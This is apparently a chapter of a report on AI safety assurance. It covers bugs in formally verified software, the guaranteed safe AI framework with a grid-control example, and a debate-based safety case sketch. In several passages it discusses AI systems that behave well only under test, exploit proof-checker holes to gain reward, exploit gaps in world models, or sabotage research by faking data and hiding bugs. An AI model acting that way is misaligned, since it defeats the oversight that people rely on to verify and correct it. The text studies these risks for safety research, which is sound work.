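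An independent auditor would need more than the developer's published account. When Redwood first reviewed OpenAI's draft, it could not evaluate some key claims. OpenAI then added the most important missing facts, but Redwood still judged that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting its evidence. The post still omits the amount of reinforcement learning involved, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that nearly all of its experiments put more samples under pressure than the accident did. To check this, an auditor would need confidential access to that figure and to the training logs.

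## Verified software: where the bugs were found

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had a rule against grading a model's reasoning, but their training code graded it. Programmers can guard against such mismatches between design and code with formal verification, in which they prove mathematically that a program meets its specification and a computer checks the proof. Teams have done this for an operating system kernel, a compiler and several cryptography libraries. Other people have since searched this verified software for bugs, and the bugs they found show which assumptions fail even when the code itself is proved correct.

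### What a machine-checked proof covers

A specification states precisely what a program must do and what its authors assume about its surroundings. The proof shows that the program meets this specification on every input, not just the ones somebody tested.

lean-zip is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes one of lean-zip's main theorems: if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. The theorem covers every such input, far more than a tester could try. It doesn't cover how much memory the program uses. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it is useful only together with lean-zip's other proofs, such as those about the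 compression format.

In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 verified systems in practical use and deliberately avoid calling any of them "bug-free". Calling a system bug-free would also require proving that its specification is right and complete, and that the compiler preserves the program's exact meaning.

A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof assumes to be correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verification tools (such as the proof checker, compiler and build system), and whatever the program runs on, from code libraries to hardware. If all of these are correct, so is the verified program. The study aimed to find out how often any of them are incorrect.

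### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives when one fails. The servers keep the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol. Such protocols are hard to program correctly, and the developers of all three systems had machine-checked proofs that their implementations were correct.

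Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, disrupted the network and the disk during tests, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | The server deletes its old backup before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
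| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool reports success for any program if the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test should check that a photo exists, but checks the accompanying post again, so it always passes |

The shim layer is the thin layer of ordinary code that joins the verified part to the rest of the computer, for example by reading from the network. One of Verdi's bugs was in the code that receives requests:

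1. A client sends a request over the network. The network may deliver it in several pieces.
2. The server asks the operating system for the data that has arrived. The programmers assumed that one such call always returns the whole request.
3. If only part of the request has arrived, the server tries to decode that part.
4. The decoding fails, and the server crashes.

The fix is to keep collecting data until the request is complete. The proof did not need to change, because it was about what the server does with a request after decoding it.

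Another of the 11 bugs is a borderline case. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a second server crashed while listing what the first had missed. The function that crashed came from verified code and would have produced the right list on a machine with unlimited memory. But it ran out of the memory used for nested function calls, and the proof did not cover memory use.

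Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which people tend to notice. The other two were harder to notice. In one, a temporary error while opening a file could make a restarted server answer as if earlier operations had never happened.

The tool bugs were more dangerous because they affected the evidence that the software was correct. IronFleet's download package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. Without a proof, the build should have failed. But the build tool stopped reading the output after the first message, which reported zero errors, and missed the later message that the prover had crashed. It then reported success and built the program, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verification tools report failure whenever anything unexpected happens.

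IronFleet's developers dispute that one of the specification bugs is a bug. A client that gets no answer resends its request, and a server that executes both copies might add to a counter twice. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this, and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include filtering duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. Even if they are right, a programmer who relied on the proof could easily have expected more than it guaranteed.

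### Testing only the assumptions

Fonseca and colleagues then built a test kit, PK, that tests what the verified code relies on, not the verified code itself. For Verdi, they wrote three small programs that replace the verified code and connect directly to the shim layer. Each checks one property that the proof depends on, for instance that messages between servers arrive unaltered. Meanwhile, PK duplicates and reorders network packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors, as real networks and operating systems may do.

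PK tests the verification tools by giving them programs that should fail verification. It tests a specification by deliberately breaking the implementation and checking whether the proof still succeeds. Random changes to one of IronFleet's functions exposed the missing rule about duplicates after 18 attempts on average, while changes to another function took about 8,000 attempts.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the memory crash, the faulty photo test and a tool bug that appears when a user interrupts the verifier. The researchers already knew about these bugs when they designed PK, so 13 out of 16 is not an estimate of how well it would do on a new system. PK's advantage is that it targets a small amount of code. All 16 bugs arose in or around the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted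 computing base.

### CompCert: a compiler with a verified core

A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. If it mistranslates the program, a proof about the original may not hold for the translation. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that much of its translation preserves the program's meaning.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested the verified compiler CompCert and ten other C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. It compiles each program with several compilers and compares the outputs. If one output differs from the rest, its compiler is probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler silently produced wrong code at some point.

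CompCert also had bugs. It miscompiled a function that checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, so the function returned "no". This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, the part of the compiler that first reads the program. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Two further bugs came from a gap in the proof's description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted a limit on the size of one number in an instruction because the developers assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject numbers that were too large. This assumption was fail-safe, because the assembler did reject them and users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

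Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster, though they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

### seL4: a published list of assumptions

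seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Huang and colleagues put the effort of building and verifying it at about 31 person-years. Its developers also did something unusual and published a plain-language list of what they had not proved. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct;
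- the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts;
- the code that manages the processor's caches is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state;
- no other device overwrites the kernel's memory;
- the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak.

The last item matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret, and the developers write that they know it is false. The proof covers leaks through storage inside the kernel but not leaks through timing. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, since these are much more likely to cause trouble. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and they become the main difficulty when the proof is about the world as well as the program.

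Attackers can exploit timing because programs that share no memory still share a processor. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a Trojan program built to pass a secret to a spy program. The Trojan signals by reading either a lot of its own memory or very little. This changes the contents of the processor's caches, which makes the spy's code run measurably slower or faster. As *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the seL4 verification had no concept of time, so it could not rule out this kind of leak.

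The Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploited processor behaviour to read memory that a program had no right to see. The release notes for seL4 9.0.0 (2018) describe defences against both on Intel-type processors. The default defence against Spectre protected the kernel but did not stop user programs from attacking each other. None of this contradicted the proof, but it would have surprised a user who had heard only that seL4 was proved secure.

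Stopping timing leaks has taken years because it needs new hardware. The kernel must either divide a cache between programs or clear it and wait for a fixed time before switching programs. Earlier research that Sison summarizes found that common Intel-type and Arm processors had no instruction to clear some of the hardware state involved, so no kernel, even a verified one, could have closed every timing channel on them. Hardware designers have since added the missing features to an experimental open-source processor, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) gives a proof for kernels that holds if the hardware meets a stated contract. The proof replaces an assumption known to be false with one that a chip maker can satisfy and a tester can check.

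A published assumption can still be false, as two bugs in seL4 showed. The security fixes in seL4's release notes for version 13.0.0 (2024) affected only unverified configurations or unverified parts of the kernel, but the notes for version 16.0.0 (2026) describe two bugs that also affected verified configurations. In the first, a program with enough privileges could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to do cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The developers rated this bug critical, and every earlier version had it. In the second, a value in one of the processor's registers could pass from one program to another. According to the notes, the verification assumes that both cache maintenance and switching between programs work correctly. Cache management was already on the published list of assumptions, so the list identified where to look, but finding the bug still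 required someone to check.

Sison reports another gap, between seL4's abstract specification and its English reference manual. The proof shows that the code matches the specification, but nobody has yet proved that the specification guarantees what the manual tells programmers to expect. A project to verify software running on top of seL4 had to assume that it does.

### Over 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

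*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent tried to find inputs that made lean-zip misbehave. The agent mostly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

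No memory fault was found in the verified code, but one was found in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. This sum is a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes and may copy far more than that into them. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

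The agent also found a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved any theorem about this parser. It tried to reserve as much memory as a header specified, without first comparing that size with the real file. The ordinary unzip program makes this comparison.

The absence of memory faults is impressive, but it is not due only to the theorems. The agent had no information about the theorems and attributed the result to Lean's type system, which prevents many such faults even in code without theorems. The theorems are about whether a program's output is correct, and a fuzzer that checks for crashes and memory faults is a weak test of that.

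### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that affected proofs themselves. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the company came across it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean has two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. The proof checker uses a logical definition, and the other version is fast compiled code. The two were supposed to agree, but when asked for a single byte at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the entire original text.

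This disagreement does not normally matter for proofs, because the checker ignores the compiled code. But Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a fact, which is much faster for large calculations. By combining the two versions, Trail of Bits proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this gave a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as correct. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement five days after it.

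A reader could have spotted the trick without knowing about the bug. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem's proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. For the false proof, it listed three standard axioms of Lean's logic and a fourth whose name contained `native_decide`, which meant that the proof also relied on the compiler. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, does not accept such proofs.

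The fourth entry was so specific because of a change that Breitner (2026) had announced in *Heads up* in February. Before the change, all proofs of this kind cited the same general axiom about trusting compiled results. Now each compiled calculation adds its own axiom, which states the result that the proof takes on trust.

This is a good model for safety arguments. People who write safety cases usually list their assumptions from memory, and may forget one or not realize that a borrowed result depends on it. Lean derives the list from the proof, so it includes the axioms behind any borrowed theorem. The list is also normally short and familiar, so an extra entry is easy to notice. Dung and Mai gave debate a tick for deceptive alignment in their table without listing the conditions behind the theorem. If those conditions had been attached to the result, as axioms are in Lean, they would have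 appeared next to the tick.

The list covers only the axioms a proof assumes, so it would not reveal a fault in the runtime or a theorem that states the wrong thing. It might also miss an error in the core proof checker. *Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports three such errors, which developers found through adversarial testing by AI and fixed by September. One of the fixes stopped certain faulty definitions from going unchecked, according to *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

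How much checking a proof needs also depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and recommends further steps for checking the malicious ones. A model rewarded whenever its proof passes has an incentive to find holes like this one, just as other models have learned to pass tests without doing the task.

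### Mistakes within the verified part

Verified code has a good but not perfect record. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities, 11 of them new, in two partly verified cryptography libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specification and proof code that counted as verified. They included a wrong constant, a missing step and a wrong multiplication rule that undermined the proofs relying on it. A proof checker cannot detect a wrong constant in a specification because it only compares the program with the specification.

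In February, four months before the latest revision of Kobeissi's paper, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of libcrux's developers, wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) acknowledges the same weakness in an older library, HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular kinds of computer.

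AI systems are making proofs less work to write, but the specification still has to be right. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI systems helped write the proofs. Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it, so a mistaken proof from an AI system is unlikely to be accepted. People still had to decide what to prove. Some of the production code was too complicated to translate, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler program and proved theorems about that. The paper describes the two versions as equivalent, and this equivalence is another assumption of faithful implementation.

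Automatic translation does not avoid the problem either. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) found differences between original Rust code and its translation by Hax, one of the tools Klaus and colleagues used. Klaus and colleagues knew of such differences and kept to simple functions that they thought would translate reliably.

### Did the failures move?

One reading of this history is that proofs work where people apply them. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. They also sampled bug reports from four comparable unverified systems, and all four had protocol bugs within a single year. They attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its proved properties only if the programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

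On the other reading, a proof removes one class of failure and leaves those that come from whatever it assumes. Saying that the failures "moved" there is slightly misleading, because unverified systems have bugs in those places too. Of the 555 bug reports in the sample, 12 concerned the protocol, 230 concerned storage on a single machine, and 160 concerned management tools. A perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs, although some of these may have been among the worst. The danger is that people hear "verified" and stop looking for the remaining bugs.

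Where people find bugs also depends on where they look. Fonseca and colleagues concluded that the bugs lay at the edge of the verified code and not deeper in the system, but they had excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their search. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on their paper, makes the same point and adds that the verified parts could also have had undiscovered bugs. In 2026, with AI systems doing much of the searching, people found bugs in Lean's runtime and in its core proof checker.

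Carey proposed making the shutdown of AI systems depend on one small, rigorously verified module. On this evidence, such a module could well be free of bugs in the parts its developers had proved correct. They would still have to test the code that passes it the shutdown command and the code that carries out its decision, much as PK tested Verdi's shim layer but not the protocol.

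## Guaranteed safe AI: a proof that is only as good as its world model

A program can meet its specification and still cause a blackout if the people who wrote the specification misunderstood the power grid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to reduce this risk by extending formal verification from an AI system's code to the system's effects on the world. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

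Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests alone cannot give strong assurance about a powerful AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. A proof can cover every case, but only within the mathematical model it uses.

### The form of the guarantee

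The framework adds three components to the AI system:

- The world model lists, for each state of the world and each action, what might happen next.
- The safety specification gives a controller a value between 0 and 1 relative to a world model, for example the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The verifier calculates this value or a limit on it, ideally with a proof that other people can check.

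The system qualifies if the value lies in a range that society has agreed to accept. A typical guarantee is that in every world the model allows, the controller breaks the specification with probability at most δ. A verifier might instead prove that a bad event can never happen, or only produce an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and consider only levels 8 to 10 sufficient for strong guarantees.

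The AI proposes an action, and a gatekeeper allows it only if it comes with a valid proof. The verifier can check the proof without looking inside the AI, so developers don't need to know what the AI's goals are or whether its training went well. This removes some of the assumptions behind debate and human feedback.

The framework needs an accurate world model. Under its definition, the model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and overestimate the possibilities if it can't be exact.

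### Two ways to express doubt

A world model can include Bayesian uncertainty, which means assigning a probability to each of several possible models. Suppose a controller fails with probability 1 in 10,000 under one model and 1 in 100 under another, and engineers give the first model a 95% chance of being right and the second 5%. The overall risk of failure is then about 0.06%.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, applies when nobody can defend any particular probability. The model gives only a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to use the worst one. In the same example, the guaranteed limit would be 1 in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way. The model lists everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks each possibility.

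Nora Ammann, another co-author, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if no one knows what the temperature will be.

### A worked example: keeping a grid at 50 hertz

Grid balancing is one of the applications that supporters of the framework mention most. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Suppose an AI system controls a large set of batteries, and the specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz.

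Let x be the grid frequency's difference from 50 Hz. In a very simple world model, x changes each second by u + d. The term u is the batteries' correction, which can be up to 0.05 Hz in either direction. The term d covers everything else that happens on the grid and can take any value up to 0.02 Hz in either direction. The uncertainty about d is Knightian because the model assigns no probabilities to its values.

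The gatekeeper allows a correction only if it brings x to within 0.48 Hz of zero. If the AI proposes anything else, the gatekeeper makes the smallest allowed correction instead. The proof is short:

1. If x is currently within 0.5 Hz of zero, a correction of 0.02 Hz is always enough to satisfy the gatekeeper, and the batteries can supply 0.05 Hz.
2. The disturbance d then adds at most 0.02 Hz, so x is still within 0.5 Hz a second later.
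3. If the frequency starts in the permitted range, it therefore stays there forever, whatever the AI proposes.

This result is strong because it holds even if the AI is trying to cause a blackout. But it holds only if d never exceeds 0.02 Hz, the batteries always respond, and frequency is all that matters.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, describes this as the most severe blackout in the European system in over 20 years and the first ever due to overvoltage. According to its expert panel, voltages rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. No AI controller caused the blackout, but the proof above would not have covered such an event. The theorem would still have been true, but its model has no variable for voltage, and a cascade of disconnecting generators would break the limit on d.

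Engineers could respond by widening the limit on d. But if they raise it to 0.06 Hz, no controller can be proved safe, because the batteries can offset only 0.05 Hz. A steady push of 0.06 Hz would take the frequency out of range in less than a minute. Failing to find a proof is a fail-safe outcome, and a useful one, since the engineers would learn that they need to buy more batteries or protect the generators. By contrast, leaving voltage out of the model is dangerous because the proof still succeeds and nobody gets a warning.

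### Putting a number on the model's errors

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk that the model is wrong. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

The grid controller takes one step per second, or 86,400 a day. If ε is one in a million, the chance of at least one model error is about 8% per day. To keep that chance near 3% per year, ε would have to be one in a billion. These are again worst-case figures.

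The verifier cannot supply ε. Engineers would have to estimate it from experience, and experience with human operators may not apply to an AI system. An AI that searches hard for profitable actions may find those for which the model is wrong. If the batteries also affect voltage, for example, the AI could choose among the permitted corrections in a way that pushes the voltage up. The chance of an error then depends on what the AI is trying to do, which the approach was supposed to make irrelevant.

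Ammann proposes a partial defence against hidden effects of this kind: requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it has at most one bit of influence. Where this is too strict, designers could limit the number of acceptable solutions. In the grid example, the gatekeeper usually allows a wide range of corrections, so the AI has many to choose from. The defence limits what the AI can do with a gap in the model, but the only correct solution to the modelled problem may still be bad in reality.

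### Monitoring the model while the system runs

The framework also includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model and switches control to a simpler backup system if they don't match. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the backup has a less demanding specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, so it can keep working when the main model fails.

Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, not that the main controller is safe indefinitely. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over immediately. This makes the proofs much easier, but the model still has to be right about which situations the backup can recover from.

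A monitor also needs the right measurements and enough time. One that tracked only frequency would have detected the Iberian blackout late. ENTSO-E lists a loss of 355 megawatts in Granada at 12:32:57 and dates the blackout to 12:33. A voltage monitor could have raised the alarm earlier, but only if someone had already decided that voltage mattered.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before each renewal. If ε stays the same and nobody detects errors, this does not reduce the total risk, because 144 ten-minute approvals cover as many seconds as one day-long approval. Renewals help if each one starts from fresh measurements or gives people a chance to correct the model.

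### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, engineers formally verified parts of the onboard computer, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail on the way down.

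Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a sufficiently cautious model still supports useful conclusions about reality. One example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers could not simulate the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. A rough model can therefore be good enough to work with, but Ammann acknowledges that the approximation had no certified limit on its error, so the example does not show that anyone can prove how rough the model is.

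Dickson also argues that nobody could collect the detailed starting data that a physical model requires. This is a serious problem for exact predictions but a smaller one for bounds. The grid proof requires only that the frequency start in the permitted range. If the frequency meter can be wrong by up to 0.01 Hz, the gatekeeper can tighten its limit from 0.48 to 0.47 Hz, and the proof still holds.

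The objection about the gravest threats is harder to answer. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would require simulating whole human bodies. Ammann replies that a much narrower check would be enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. The check would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether they could let the virus in. Because it is cautious, the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

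Even if the check worked, it would cover only this route to harm. A sequence that codes for a toxin, or for a virus that destroys crops, could still pass. Someone would have to think of each additional route and add it to the specification, just as someone would have had to think of voltage.

Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit every problem and works best where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safe conversation, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A commenter asked how one would write a cautious model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, but added that nobody knows a good value for N and that an AI might leak extra information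 through its response time.

Dickson's last worry is about faithful implementation. Even with a valid proof, a buyer needs a way to know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These help, but they add components that must also work.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, made a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Developers who adopt the framework still have the problem of convincing others that the world model matches reality, so in Hatfield-Dodds's view they have only "moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

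Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They write that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also argue that a model of the world can be much simpler than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess fit on a page even though a program that plays chess well may be impossible to understand.

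So moving the problem from the AI to the world model helps when the world model is easier to check. For the grid, engineers can compare a few equations with decades of measurements instead of having to check a huge neural network. For a system that talks to people, the world model would have to include those people, and it would be at least as hard to check as the AI.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. This is true, but the framework does not require verifying the model, because the verifier checks proposed actions. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, made this reply in a comment on Ammann's post. The AI can do any calculations, as long as it produces a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. Checking a proof is simple and takes little computation compared with finding it.

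Omohundro also made the reverse argument that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit its weaknesses. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make the world easier to model.

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Defenders answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that run-time monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless for anybody who really had a guarantee. That criticism applies more to the name than to the method. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it still is, so it makes sense to have both. But people who hear "guaranteed safe" may not realize that the guarantee depends on the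 model.

### Did the critics attack a stronger claim?

Some readers of Dickson's essay complained that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Ammann likewise says the framework never promised 100% safety. They are right on this point, because the 2024 definition allows a guarantee that only limits the probability of harm. One of its examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much less than proving that everything it makes is harmless.

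Omohundro described an even more modest version, in which a biosafety board draws up a list of permitted sequences and the verified part of the machine only has to refuse everything else. This needs almost no model of biology, because the board's judgement replaces it. The remaining assumptions are that the board is right and that nobody can bypass the verified part.

However, the stronger claim comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, not from their critics. In another of their examples, they imagine an AI system that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence is below a set limit. They also imagine one that designs ways to stabilize the climate and verifies that these will not damage ecosystems. Dickson's doubts about modelling apply to both examples.

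### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA would spend £59 million on it and aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in one area, possibly grid balancing. ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement could save a great deal.

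In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's plan to fund a dedicated team to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

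The programme's new thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann writes that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann says the direction changed because AI progress has sped up and because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

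Software is also where the world model causes the least trouble. Hatfield-Dodds had supported using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. But ARIA does not present the change as a response to critics, and its stated reasons are unrelated to their objections. Its later targets still include energy, transport and medical devices.

For such systems, the thesis relies on certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. In the grid example, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 Hz is a certificate, since we can confirm in a few lines that the system never leaves it. A real grid controlled by a neural network has too many interacting parts for anyone to write down such a region by hand. Ammann expects AI systems to search for certificates and a small, trusted program to check them.

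Ammann writes that as AI does more of the search for proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Bugs in verified software already tend to turn up there and in the unverified code nearby. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people audit these parts, for example by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

AI systems will also help write the models and specifications, and a proof checker cannot detect that a model leaves out voltage. In the earlier reply to critics, Ammann argued against fully automating world modelling, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could introduce errors that nobody would notice. One open question listed in the thesis is how much help ARIA can expect from AI systems it does not fully trust.

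## A safety case sketch for debate: the assumptions written out

Most of the doubtful assumptions in guaranteed safe AI concern the world model. Debate needs doubtful assumptions about training, human judges and the setting where people use the finished system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) writes these assumptions out as a safety case. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it relies on does not exist yet. It outlines an argument that a developer might one day make, so that researchers can see what is missing.

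### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The sketch concerns a company that uses a language-model agent internally. The agent is slightly better than people at AI research. Developers give it questions that would take a person 5 to 15 working days to answer. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code, and it needs a similar safety case of its own.

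The main worry is sabotage. The agent might fake data, hide bugs in its code or put false claims in the paper. To prevent this, developers train it through debate and keep training it this way while they use it. The safety case rests on four claims, each replacing an idealization with a weaker assumption.

| Claim | Idealization it replaces | Main evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much from any other strategy | Perfect optimization | Proofs about the game, and a guarantee that the model has not held back |
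| 2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Incorruptible overseer | A proof about the debate protocol, and tests of human judges |
| 3. The error rate stays below a limit ε while the agent is in use | Faithful implementation (the system in use still behaves like the one analysed) | Continued training |
| 4. In this setting, that many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Accurate world model | Threat modelling, and a calculation |

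The first two claims rely on what UK AISI, in its research agenda, calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a system will meet a specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources, such as training time, good human data and network capacity. The developer then needs separate evidence that the real training run came close enough to that limit. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presents this as a middle ground between testing, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model behaves safely on every input, which seems too hard.

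Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, according to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and Pfau co-founded after working on the sketch.

### Has training found the best strategy?

To support claim 1, a developer first has to show that a pair of models at equilibrium exists, and that the estimator, Bob, needs only moderately more computation than the prover, Alice. The prover-estimator protocol was unpublished when the sketch appeared, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind.

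The developer also has to show that training has settled down. The proposed evidence is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. One reader, commenting on the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online, expects debaters to keep improving with more training rather than level off. If so, developers would need some other way to know how good is good enough.

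Even if training settles, it may settle on a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence against this, which is that algorithms can quickly solve games where one player commits to a strategy first, if the game is small enough to list every situation in a table. Debate is far too large for that. One of their defeaters is that a model may have learned something from many examples that could take an enormous tree of arguments to justify step by step.

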